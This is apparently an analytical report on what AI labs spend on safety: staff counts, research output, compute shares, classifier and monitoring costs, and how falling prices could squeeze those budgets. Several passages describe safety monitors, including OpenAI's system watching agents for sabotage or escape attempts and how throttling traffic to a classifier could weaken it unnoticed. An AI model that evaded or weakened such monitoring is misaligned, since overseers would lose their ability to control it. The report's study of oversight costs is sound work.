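| $2 | $33.6bn | $6.7bn | 4% |

Even the highest of these losses is small for Alphabet. The estimate also assumes pessimistically low use, when use more than quadrupled in a year. At that rate, Google could have cut its average price by three quarters without losing API revenue.

Search advertising matters far more, bringing in $63.4 billion in the third quarter, or about $253 billion a year. Alphabet pays roughly a fifth of its advertising revenue to partners such as phone makers and browser companies, and these payments would shrink along with revenue. If search revenue fell by 20 percent and other costs stayed the same, Alphabet's operating profit would fall by about $41 billion a year, or a quarter. A fall in search revenue of less than 2 percent would cost Alphabet as much as the amount in the middle row of the table.

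Search revenue is still growing, but growth slowed from 17 percent in the second quarter to 12 percent in the third. At the October results call, an analyst asked about AI agents that could do tasks for people without using Google's search page. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Alphabet (Q3 Results)*, a stockbroker's note, explains the concern by noting that people search more than ever, but searches with AI answers earn less than traditional ones.

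Google disputes that AI is hurting Search. In his prepared remarks for Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), Pichai said that AI features were increasing the number of searches and that the cost of answers in AI Mode had fallen to its lowest level since launch. Both help Google, but neither shows that an AI answer earns as much as a page of links and advertisements. Hargreaves Lansdown describes early results from advertisements in Google's AI products as encouraging, so AI answers may eventually earn as much.

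Falling model prices could hurt Alphabet through Search. If models become very cheap to run, more companies can afford to offer free assistants that answer questions people now type into Google. Alphabet would then have less profit to spend on research but a stronger reason to spend it on better models. Google DeepMind's total budget might well grow while its safety teams found it harder to get a share.

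### Alphabet's stake in Anthropic

Alphabet also gains when one of Google DeepMind's main rivals does well. At the end of June, Alphabet valued its main group of private holdings at $124.3 billion, most of which was a stake in one unnamed company. That company is almost certainly Anthropic, which NDTV Profit's sources identified as the private company behind part of Alphabet's investment gains in 2025. The size also fits, since Google's stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at Anthropic's offering price.

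Alphabet's gains on shares, mainly its stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX, came to $135.9 billion in the first half of 2026, more than its operating profit. Almost all of these gains were on paper. In the third quarter, it recorded an $8.7 billion loss on its shareholdings. ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) reports that CNBC attributed the loss to both SpaceX and Anthropic, while TechCentral.ie mentions only SpaceX. SpaceX is the likelier cause, because Anthropic was still private then, and Alphabet generally changes the value of a private holding only when someone trades similar shares or the holding has clearly lost value.

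Alphabet's stake in Anthropic gives it a reason not to want a price war, even if Gemini could survive one. If lower prices reduced Anthropic's share price by 10 percent, Alphabet would lose at least $10 billion on paper, about three times the yearly loss in the table's middle row. It could also lose some of Anthropic's cloud business. But if Anthropic won customers from Gemini, Alphabet would recover part of the loss through its Anthropic shares and cloud sales.

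None of this money automatically reaches Google DeepMind. Alphabet would have to sell shares or borrow against them, and Pichai would then have to choose to spend the money on the lab rather than on data centres or share buybacks. If he did, $100 billion would cover about three years of Alphabet-level costs.

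## How much the labs spend on safety

Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its nearly 440 pages to risk factors, according to Mint. The first risk listed is that the company's models may behave in unintended or misaligned ways, but press reports on the filing give no figure for what Anthropic spends to prevent this.

The other two labs' accounts don't appear to have a line for safety either, so outsiders have counted staff, papers and computing power instead.

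### Safety staff

Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, made the widest count. The labs had declined to give staff figures to the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, so in early 2026 the firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety work. According to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of Olson's column, the firm found 373 among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3 percent.

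Glass.ai counted some people who are not regular employees, such as fellows on temporary contracts and outsiders who report bugs for a reward. It also missed anyone whose public profile doesn't mention safety, which is probably the larger error because these companies are so secretive. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic said that Glass.ai's figure of 119 for Anthropic's staff "materially understates" the number of people who work on reducing risks from advanced AI.

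Two months later, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company. About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to a live report on his testimony, *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). Kolter listed teams for guardrails and testing, catastrophic risks, alignment, the written rules for how models should behave, and investigations. Glass.ai had found only 254 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI combined. If 200 of those worked at OpenAI, the other two labs had 54 between them, which seems too few, so the labs were probably right that the firm had undercounted.

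Two hundred people cost OpenAI $150 million a year, assuming $750,000 each for pay and overheads. That is less than the company's operating costs for one day in the third quarter of 2026.

It would be hard to repeat Kolter's count, because OpenAI has since reorganised. It put its safety and research teams under a single leader, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied a Financial Times report in August 2026 that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. Individual jobs are also hard to classify. OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, a former head of that team, to a role on AI reasoning that has safety as a related part, according to Fortune (2025). Anyone counting safety staff would have to include him, leave him out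 or estimate how much of his job is safety work.

Google DeepMind's main group for research on existential risk is its AGI Safety and Alignment Team. In August 2024 the team said that any count from 30 to 50 was defensible for the people working on AGI alignment and frontier safety, excluding colleagues who worked on the safety of existing products. The team had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and 37 percent in the first part of 2024. It has not published a newer count, but growth of 37 percent a year would have brought it to between 56 and 94 people by August 2026. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, say that frontier safety work was once done largely within their team but is now spread over a huge number of teams across Google.

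Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind* lists seven safety groups, one of which handles tasks such as banning accounts and training models to refuse requests. Any total for Google DeepMind's safety work depends on which of these groups it includes. When someone asked the AGI safety team in 2025 how its research compared with the lab's work on capabilities, the team replied that there was more capabilities research, but that it didn't know the ratio and couldn't easily find out. If the lab's own safety researchers can't easily get the ratio, outside estimates of it deserve little confidence.

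Anthropic has not published a count of its safety staff either. Its societal impacts team, which studies how AI is changing society, had nine people in late 2025, when the company had over 2,000, according to Tom's Hardware Italia's *Queste nove persone proteggono il mondo dall'IA*. Including those nine in a count of safety staff would barely change the total, but including the engineers who protect the models from theft, or the people who train Claude to behave well, would change it much more.

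Several web pages list each lab's safety staff as a percentage of its workforce, but these percentages are not usable evidence. The pages appear to be machine-written, cite no primary data and contradict one another. The one on EA Crux Project gives a headcount and a percentage for Anthropic that together imply a company of roughly 250 to 500 people, a fraction of its real size.

### Published research

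*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counts publications instead of people. Its author collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. The author then used a Google model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author counted a publication as safety research if the probability for safety was above one half, and fitted a curve to each lab's share of safety research over time.

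OpenAI's share rose, Google DeepMind's rose slightly, and Anthropic's clearly fell. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its output around 2023, but acknowledged that the fall may only reflect its product teams publishing more.

The result for Anthropic is weaker than it looks because the study left out the separate alignment website where the company puts much of its safety research. More than a dozen posts appear only there, including the results of a joint safety test with OpenAI. If 10 of the 30 posts on the main site in some year were about safety, the share would be 33 percent. Adding 15 safety posts from the alignment site would raise it to 25 out of 45, or 56 percent. If Anthropic moved more of its safety posts to the alignment site over time, that alone could make the measured share fall. The author has accepted the criticism and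 said a new version would include the missing posts.

OpenAI's sample averages only six posts a year, so a single post can change a year's share by 17 percentage points. The margins of error for the three labs overlap or nearly overlap, so any ranking of them is doubtful.

A larger problem is that all three labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, because rivals would use it, but they lose little by publishing most safety research. Safety's share of papers therefore probably overstates its share of effort. But Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of work on biology and other sciences unrelated to Gemini, which makes safety's share look smaller there.

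Some safety work never becomes a paper. Shah and Farquhar write that most of their team's recent effort on supervising stronger AI systems has gone into experiments with debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a weaker judge. The team has not yet published those experiments. It has also advised more than 70 outside research projects in two years, which takes staff time but may not produce any papers for the lab.

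The study's author calls the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index a much better version of the same exercise. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, has outside experts grade the labs on areas such as risk assessment and governance, which covers far more than a list of titles does. But the grades describe a lab's practices, and a lab can get a respectable grade without disclosing what it spends.

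### Computing power

Labs say even less about how they divide their chips. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) tell applicants that the AGI safety team has "substantial amounts of compute", but they give no number, and a job advertisement would be expected to make such a claim. In 2023 OpenAI promised one safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but that doesn't show how much the team used.

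The best figure for actual use is the one from Anthropic quoted earlier, which put safety research at about 6 percent of research computing in a sample week of July 2026. Because the sample covers only one week, a single big training run or safety experiment could have skewed the share. The figure also depends on which experiments the company classed as safety research.

A lab can devote a low share of its computing to safety without neglecting it, because many safety experiments study an existing model, which takes far fewer chips than training a new one. In a 2025 hiring post, Google DeepMind's safety team said its biggest shortage by far was people, so more chips might not have helped it much without more people to use them.

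### A rough estimate for Anthropic

These figures give a rough range for Anthropic's safety spending in the first half of 2026. The table uses a headcount of about 5,300, which thezvi takes from the prospectus. This is the September figure, so it overstates the workforce earlier in the year. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill went to training, research and internal use.

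| First half of 2026 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff as a share of 5,300 (assumed) | 5% (265 people) | 10% (530 people) | 20% (1,060 people) |
| Yearly cost per person (assumed) | $0.5m | $0.75m | $1m |
| **Staff cost for the half-year** | $66m | $199m | $530m |
| Safety share of research computing (assumed) | 2% | 6% | 20% |
| **Computing cost for the half-year** | $119m | $356m | $1,186m |
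| **Total** | $185m | $555m | $1,716m |
| Total as a share of revenue ($16.29bn) | 1.1% | 3.4% | 10.5% |
| Total as a share of cash and short-term investments at the end of June ($131.7bn) | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

The assumed cost per person is based on the $550,000 salary that OpenAI offered for a new head of preparedness, according to Fortune. Most researchers are less senior and probably earn less in cash, but shares, taxes and office space add to their cost. The middle figure for computing uses the share from the July week, while the low and high shares are guesses. The table leaves out payments to outside evaluators and the cost of running filters each time a customer uses a model.

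Computing makes up about two thirds of the total in every column. Assigning one more percentage point of staff to safety costs about $20 million over the half-year, while assigning one more point of research computing costs $59 million. The two would be equal only if each safety employee cost $2.2 million a year. That is conceivable at Anthropic, where employees hold shares worth an average of $44 million each. But most of that wealth probably comes from the rise in the share price since they received the shares, so it doesn't measure what Anthropic pays them now.

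Figures from OpenAI provide a rough check on the middle estimate of $356 million. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher there used more than $600 worth of AI models a day at API prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 (OpenAI, 2026). If Anthropic's 530 safety staff in the middle case used models at these rates for 125 days, it would cost about $40 million at the lower rate and $464 million at the higher one. The middle estimate lies within that range. But API prices include a profit margin, use was lower earlier in the year, and neither figure covers the cost of training experimental models.

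Revenue has grown much faster than the workforce, which makes safety wages easier to afford. Anthropic's yearly revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, according to Mint. If a tenth of employees worked on safety throughout, at $750,000 each, their cost would have fallen from 5.4 percent of revenue to 1.1 percent without any staff cuts.

In the earlier example, a 20 percent price cut would have lost Anthropic $3.26 billion of revenue. Closing every safety team would have recovered about a sixth of that in the middle case and about half in the high case. It would have saved even less cash, because Anthropic must pay for most of its chips whether or not it uses them. Managers who needed billions would have to find most of the money elsewhere. They might still cut safety research, either because they asked every department to save the same percentage or because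 they placed little value on the work.

### Work that is both safety and product

Two careful people can produce very different safety budgets from the same accounts, because some training makes a model both safer and easier to sell. For example, a customer who asks a coding agent to fix one bug doesn't want it to delete a database on the way, so training the agent to do only what the customer asked serves both purposes. Suppose this training costs $100 million and the lab would have paid for it anyway to please customers. A budget that counts everything that makes models safer includes the whole $100 million, while one that counts only what the lab spends purely for safety includes none of it.

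The distinction also affects who would keep paying in a downturn. If Amodei is right that safety helps sales, a lab might spend more on making its models behave reliably during a price war, since reliability is one reason for customers to pay more than the lowest price. Today's customers have much less reason to pay for research on supervising systems far more capable than people, so that research depends on managers willing to fund it from reserves or from the profits of other work.

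Safety and sales can also conflict, as with the strict biology filters that rivals use as a selling point against Claude.

More of the Google DeepMind safety team's work now goes into products. The team used to avoid problems that were current priorities for Gemini, because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future dangers. Shah and Farquhar say the team now works on them because today's models are probably similar enough to the ones that will speed up AI research. Its new Deep Alignment group works with the Gemini teams to get its methods into the released model. The team's interpretability researchers gave up most of their work on sparse autoencoders, a popular method, after mainly negative results. They have since helped build probes, small detectors that check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse, into Google's production safeguards.

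Shah and Farquhar expect a growing fraction of the team's effort to go into putting its research into practice. They give technical reasons for this shift, not financial ones, but it may make the team's budget safer, because cutting the team would also hurt the Gemini product. They also plan to continue research on aligning very powerful systems, which would be easier to cut because no product team relies on it yet.

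The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tried to identify the kinds of safety research that AI companies have little reason to do. It sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches, and asked whether reputation, regulation or a more useful product would give the companies a reason to pursue each one. Three areas had few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives: studying models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw (known as model organisms), studying the risks of many AI systems interacting, and designing systems to be safe from the start. The institute thought progress in all three might be slow without money or effort from governments, universities or philanthropists.

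Anthropic has since published more work on model organisms, so a weak commercial incentive doesn't always stop a lab from doing this research. But Anthropic's revenue was growing quickly at the time, and a lab under financial pressure might choose differently.

### A third of the research budget

In 2023 the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted funding for this work to be comparable to funding for making AI more capable.

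None of the three labs appears to have publicly adopted the target. OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing, made a few months earlier, was smaller and covered only one kind of cost. Nobody outside the labs could check whether a lab had met the target, because no lab publishes its safety budget. The answer would also depend on the definition of safety work, since a lab that counted all instruction-following training would come much closer to a third than one that counted only research without commercial use.

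A third of Anthropic's research computing in the first half of 2026 would have been about $2 billion, more than the whole high estimate in the table, including wages. Going from 6 percent to a third would have taken another $1.6 billion of computing, or a little over 1 percent of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in June. The company could easily have afforded that, but it was short of chips. Most of the extra computing would have had to come from training new models or serving customers, so the main drawback would have been a delayed model or lost sales.

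## Safety costs that rise with each use of a model

The cost of safety filters depends on how much customers use a lab's models. An experiment on how a model reasons, however, costs the same whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so managers can set a research budget once a year.

Most safeguards cost money to develop as well as to run. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping people make weapons. The company invited 405 people to attack an early version and paid out $95,000 in total. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports that training a filter directly on very long prompts made the training more than ten times as expensive. The payouts and the training are both development costs, so they don't grow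 with sales.

### Filters on customers' requests

Anthropic's filters are classifiers, models that estimate whether a request or an answer is dangerous. Sharma and colleagues estimated that the 2025 version added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model it guarded. That version used two classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons only. The researchers calculated the figure from estimated token costs on a random sample of Claude.ai traffic and assumed an efficient setup.

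A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a system that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and uses far less computing. A lightweight detector screens all traffic and passes about 5.5 percent of it to a classifier that needs more computing. The paper lists the system's relative computing cost as 3.5 percent, measured against the previous generation of classifiers, not against running Claude. If those earlier classifiers added 23.7 percent to the computing cost of running Claude, the new ones would add about 0.8 percent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar figure of roughly 1 percent for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0.

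The percentage depends on which model the system guards. Nearly all of the system's cost comes from the separate classifier, which costs about the same to run whether the model is large or small. If the classifier adds 1 percent to the cost of running a large model, it would add about 5 percent for a model that costs one-fifth as much to run.

This may explain why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a higher figure. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that classifiers against biological weapons are "close to 5% of total inference costs" (the costs of running a finished model) in some models. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) dates the essay to 26 January 2026. Amodei may have had cheaper models in mind, or models that still used older classifiers.

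Anthropic spent roughly $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If classifiers took 5 percent of that spending for every model, they cost about $122 million, or 0.7 percent of revenue. If they took 1 percent of the spending, they cost $24 million. Both figures are below the middle estimate of $199 million for the wages of Anthropic's safety staff.

Filters also lose sales when they block harmless requests. The 2025 classifiers increased refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, while the 2026 system refused 0.05 percent of requests in a month-long trial on real traffic. If refused requests would have earned as much as the average request, Anthropic would have lost $62 million of revenue in the first half of 2026 at the older rate and $8 million at the newer one. The loss could be larger, since a customer whose request is refused may take all of their business elsewhere.

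Google does not appear to have published a comparable percentage. Kramár and colleagues give only relative costs, for filters that look for requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They warn that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of serving customers. The probes that Google has built into Gemini cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model filter. A combination that uses Flash only when the probe is unsure costs about a fiftieth as much as using Flash every time. If using Flash every time doubled the cost of serving customers, the combination would add about 2 percent, but Google has not confirmed such a figure for its products.

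None of the three labs seems to publish what it spends on people who review suspected abuse. Suppose a lab handles 100 million requests a day, its filters flag 0.05 percent of them, and a reviewer needs three minutes for each. That makes 50,000 cases and 2,500 hours of work a day, enough for more than 300 reviewers. If use doubles, the lab needs twice as many, and cheaper chips won't reduce their wages. A lab of that size would probably let software settle most cases and have people check a sample.

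### OpenAI's 20 percent

The highest recent figure comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which the company posted on 18 August 2026 while it was pausing some training. It says a new monitoring system uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", and that this share varies a lot between kinds of work.

The system covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and tests of finished or partly trained models. In both cases, OpenAI requires the system only when the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After deciding on 7 August that its unreleased Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools.

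The post does not require this monitoring for customers' use of Sol or cheaper models. Its wording on Astra could include the customers who received that model in September, but the 20 percent estimate was made before that release. A spokesperson told The Register that the cost reflects internal research and that OpenAI will not pass it on to customers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

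Monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing used by the monitored work. As the Spanish technology site Xataka correctly explains, this is not 20 percent of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* wrongly described OpenAI as dedicating a fifth of a computing cluster to policing models. If OpenAI had 500 units of computing and the monitored work used 100 of them, monitoring would take another 20, or 4 percent of the total. OpenAI has not said how much of its computing it monitors. In a monitored training run, the 20 percent applies only to the computing that generates the model's answers and actions, not to the computing that then adjusts the model.

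The percentage that a customer filter adds to costs also depends on which costs are counted. Epoch AI estimates that about $1.8 billion of the roughly $6 billion OpenAI spent on computing in 2024 went to running models. A filter that added 5 percent to the cost of running models would have added only 1.5 percent to total computing costs.

The 20 percent figure also excludes staff costs. When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who must stop the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Keeping one person from each team at work around the clock would take about 13 employees, or nearly $10 million a year at $750,000 each. Having them on call from home would cost less. Anthropic also warned in its July 2026 safety roadmap that monitoring could affect productivity, according to Xataka, but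 it gave no figure like OpenAI's.

### Where the costs fall in the accounts

Filtering a paying customer's requests is part of the cost of serving that customer, so it should appear in cost of revenue and lower the gross margin. Monitoring a training run is a research cost, which increases the operating loss but leaves the gross margin unchanged. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on computing for running models and $4.1 billion on computing for training.

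OpenAI's internal "compute margin" subtracts only the cost of running models for paying users, according to Fortune (2025). Filters on free users' requests may therefore not lower this margin, though OpenAI still has to pay for them.

When a paying customer sends a request, the lab earns a fee at about the same time as it runs the filter, so the fee can cover the filter. No customer pays for a training run, and the lab has to monitor the run months before it can sell the model, which it may decide never to do. The money for monitoring must come from investors or from profit on models already on sale, and at OpenAI customers covered only 43 percent of all costs in the third quarter of 2026. The bill for monitoring research would double if OpenAI doubled its monitored training, but it would stay the same if customers doubled their use of ChatGPT.

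A price cut therefore affects this bill only indirectly, by leaving less money for research as a whole. Monitoring also reduces how much research that money buys. With a 20 percent surcharge, a $100 million budget for monitored inference pays for $83 million of research. Safety tests also incur the surcharge if they give a capable model access to tools.

The cost of monitoring a researcher depends on how much they use the models. The median OpenAI researcher used about $600 worth of models a day in August. If all of that had been Astra with tools, monitoring would have added $120 a day, or $30,000 over 250 working days. For a researcher who used $7,000 a day, it would have added $350,000 over the same period. These figures are based on API prices, so the cost to OpenAI is lower.

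### The same safeguard at two prices

Suppose a lab spends $1.50 to serve a million tokens, and monitoring adds 20 percent, or $0.30. The table shows the effect of competition forcing the price down from $10 to $2 while both costs stay the same. The 20 percent is OpenAI's figure for research, so applying it to customers is an assumption.

| Per million tokens | Price of $10 | Price of $2 |
|---|---|---|
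| Gross profit without monitoring | $8.50 (85% margin) | $0.50 (25% margin) |
| Cost of monitoring | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Gross profit with monitoring | $8.20 (82% margin) | $0.20 (10% margin) |
| Share of gross profit that monitoring takes | about 4% | 60% |

Switching off the monitoring would increase gross profit by less than 4 percent at the higher price, which is hardly enough to justify risking a scandal. At the lower price, it would increase gross profit by 150 percent. To earn as much with the monitoring on, the lab would have to sell two and a half times as many tokens. A lab that monitors its model loses money on every token if the price falls below $1.80, while a rival that doesn't can charge as little as $1.50 without a loss.

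The general rule is:

*share of gross profit = overhead × (1 − gross margin) / gross margin*

The overhead is the safeguard's cost as a fraction of the serving cost, and the gross margin excludes the safeguard's cost. The next table applies the rule to Anthropic's published overheads and treats Amodei's 5 percent as an addition to the serving cost. The first two margins are close to those reported for Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2026.

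| Overhead | 85% margin | 39% margin | 25% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (Anthropic's 2026 system on Opus 4.0) | 0.2% | 2% | 3% |
| 5% (Amodei, some models) | 0.9% | 8% | 15% |
| 23.7% (Anthropic's 2025 system) | 4% | 37% | 71% |

A lab with a high margin could afford even the 2025 classifiers. At a lab with a 25 percent margin, those classifiers would have taken most of the money it needs for research, but the 2026 system would be a minor expense.

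### Cheaper computing

The example is pessimistic if prices fall because computing has become cheaper, since a classifier runs on the same kind of chips as the model it monitors. If the cost of serving a million tokens fell from $1.50 to $0.30, the cost of monitoring them would fall from $0.30 to $0.06. The lab could then charge $2 and keep its 82 percent margin.

Savings on this scale have happened. In June 2026, OpenAI engineers reportedly told colleagues that they had more than halved the cost of running models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users*. They had applied the savings to people who use ChatGPT without an account, and it was unclear whether the full product would benefit as much. Cunningham and colleagues found that the cost of their classifier also fell to a third when they moved to a newer model and ran it more efficiently.

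This helps only to the extent that costs fall as fast as prices. When OpenAI cut the price of its small model Luna by 80 percent in July, the efficiency gains it listed came to roughly 30 percent. If the cost of Luna's filters also fell by 30 percent, they still took up three and a half times as large a share of revenue as before. The savings must also apply to the filter. If a lab switches to a smaller model but keeps the same classifier, its serving costs fall while its checking costs stay the same.

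### More efficient classifiers

Better design has lowered costs faster than cheaper chips have. At a 1 percent overhead, the safeguard in the example costs 1.5 cents per million tokens instead of 30, and the margin at a price of $2 falls only from 25 percent to 24.25 percent.

Anthropic reached that figure by looking for a few kinds of dangerous content, which let a cheap detector clear nearly 95 percent of traffic. Monitoring an agent for theft, sabotage or attempts to escape its limits may not get as cheap. OpenAI's system still costs 20 percent, even though it also begins with cheap detectors that read the model's internal activity. Its later stages examine whole sequences of actions, which takes far more computing than judging a single answer. If customers give agents more long tasks, and labs monitor those agents as closely as OpenAI monitors its research, per-use safety costs could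 rise again despite better classifiers.

### Customers, insurers and law

A lab might keep an expensive safeguard because someone else insists on it, as customers are likely to do when it protects them. A company that lets an agent work on its files has good reason to pay for monitoring that stops the agent from deleting them. It has much less reason to pay for a filter against biological weapons, which mostly protects other people and occasionally blocks legitimate requests from the company's own chemists.

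An insurer that had to pay for the damage would demand safeguards. That could work for ordinary losses such as a leaked customer database, but Anthropic warns in its prospectus of catastrophic incidents that nobody would insure.

That leaves the law to secure safeguards against the worst risks. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that some AI companies had no such classifiers and that nothing required the others to keep theirs. He fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company saves money by dropping its classifiers although all would be better off if everyone kept them. He thinks voluntary standards and outside testing may help, but that government may ultimately have to act. He would have it start with transparency requirements and pass narrower laws later, perhaps soon for biological weapons. According to Xataka, the commentator Ethan Mollick similarly argued after OpenAI's August post for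 common standards backed by financial incentives, because a less scrupulous lab could gain weeks or months by skipping the safeguards.

If every lab in the example had to spend the $0.30 on monitoring, all of them could charge $2.30 instead of $2 and earn the same gross profit per token as without it. A lab that raised its price alone would lose customers to rivals that still charged $2. A legal requirement therefore protects monitoring in a price war only if it also binds the cheapest competitors, including companies that host open-weight models.

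Someone would also have to check how well the filters run, since a lab can save money without removing them. In Anthropic's 2026 system, almost all of the cost comes from the 5.5 percent of traffic that goes to the second classifier. Sending half as much traffic to that classifier would cut the cost nearly in half, and customers would probably not notice.

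## What happened to safety work when money or prices changed

Several times since 2023, a lab's finances, prices or safety work has changed sharply enough for outsiders to see what happened next. Such an event is a natural experiment if only one thing changes. In each event below, more than one thing changed, so interpreting it requires knowing what else changed at the time.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing

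The claim that management's priorities decide safety spending is easiest to test when a lab says beforehand what it will spend. OpenAI did so on 5 July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI gave the work four years and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

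Ten months later OpenAI dissolved the team. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received close to a fifth of that computing. Its share came through an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused requests for extra chips between budgets. The team published experiments in December 2023 on controlling a strong model with a weaker one, but one source said the shortage of computing held back its more ambitious ideas.

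OpenAI's promise was so vague that a breach would be hard to prove. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the last year. OpenAI also pledged the computing power to the problem as a whole and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company toward the promise.

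Even on a generous reading of OpenAI's promise, safety work's share of the company's computing power would have shrunk quickly, because the promise was a share of what the company had in July 2023. If that was 100 units a year and the total then doubled every year, 20 units a year for safety would be 20 percent of the total in the first year but only 2.5 percent in the fourth. Five units a year would fall from 5 percent to 0.6 percent.

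Lack of money is a poor explanation for what happened, because investors covered OpenAI's heavy losses in 2024. If safety budgets depend on investor capital, we would expect safety research at such a lab to be well supplied.

Chips may have been harder to get than money, though. A lab that cannot buy enough chips has to divide them among customers, new models and safety research, however much cash it holds. Rising sales can then hurt safety research, because the lab earns more by using each chip to serve customers.

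Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. The team then lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts favour the priorities claim, because the first would mean that one executive's standing mattered more to safety research than the company's finances did, and the second that OpenAI never seriously tried to keep its promise.

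The sources were anonymous, and people close to a team may exaggerate how badly its managers treated it. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike made part of the complaint publicly when he resigned, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

OpenAI moved the roughly 25 people who remained to other teams rather than dismissing them. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. The total safety budget may therefore not have fallen, but long-term research that wasn't tied to an upcoming product suffered.

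Altman later reaffirmed the promise in different terms, saying that at least 20 percent of the company's computing would go to "safety measures", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Those measures could include tests before a release and filters on ChatGPT, so OpenAI could keep this promise without giving long-term research any more computing.

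### Falling prices and growing teams

Token prices fell steeply after 2022, yet Google DeepMind's AGI safety team grew by more than a third in both 2023 and 2024. This growth alone doesn't show that falling prices do no harm to safety work.

Sales rose much faster than prices fell, which weakens this conclusion. Anthropic's revenue grew about 115-fold between 2023 and 2025. If its average price per token fell by 90 percent in that time, it must have sold about 1,150 times as many tokens. A company whose revenue grows that fast can hire more safety researchers whatever it charges per token. Its experience is weak evidence about a company whose prices fall while its sales stay flat.

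Better models probably caused several of these changes at once, by attracting customers and investors and making safety work more urgent. All three claims about who pays for safety predict larger teams in those years, so the growth is not evidence for one over the others. A useful test would need a period when a lab's prices and revenue fell together. Neither Anthropic's published accounts nor OpenAI's leaked ones contain such a period.

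Google DeepMind is a partial comparison, because Alphabet pays for it mainly from advertising. Its AGI safety team grew without relying on Gemini sales, which suggests that a safety team doesn't need revenue from AI models if a rich parent company wants the work done. But this was one team of a few dozen people, at a time when Alphabet had strong reasons of its own to expand AI research.

A safety team can also grow while its share of the lab's research shrinks. This would happen, for example, if the team grew by 37 percent, from 30 people to 41, in a year when the lab's other research doubled.

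### Price cuts and a harder funding round

OpenAI came closer to a real shortage in the second half of 2026. Between June and September it cut the price of its cheapest model line by about 90 percent, and in the autumn it had to shrink a funding round and give investors more time. According to Dina, OpenAI forecast in a July presentation that from 2026 to 2030 it would spend $278 billion more cash than it took in. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to go public at a lower valuation than in the funding round unless the mood about AI improved quickly.

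OpenAI's revenue still rose by about half between the second and third quarters, though the price cuts may have kept it from rising further. Raising money from investors did become harder, but they were still offering billions.

OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, to save computing power. Generating video takes a lot of computing, so closing Sora freed more chips than cutting any safety team could have. The closure is weak evidence that OpenAI protects safety research, since managers looking for large savings would have started with a product like Sora even if they cared little about safety.

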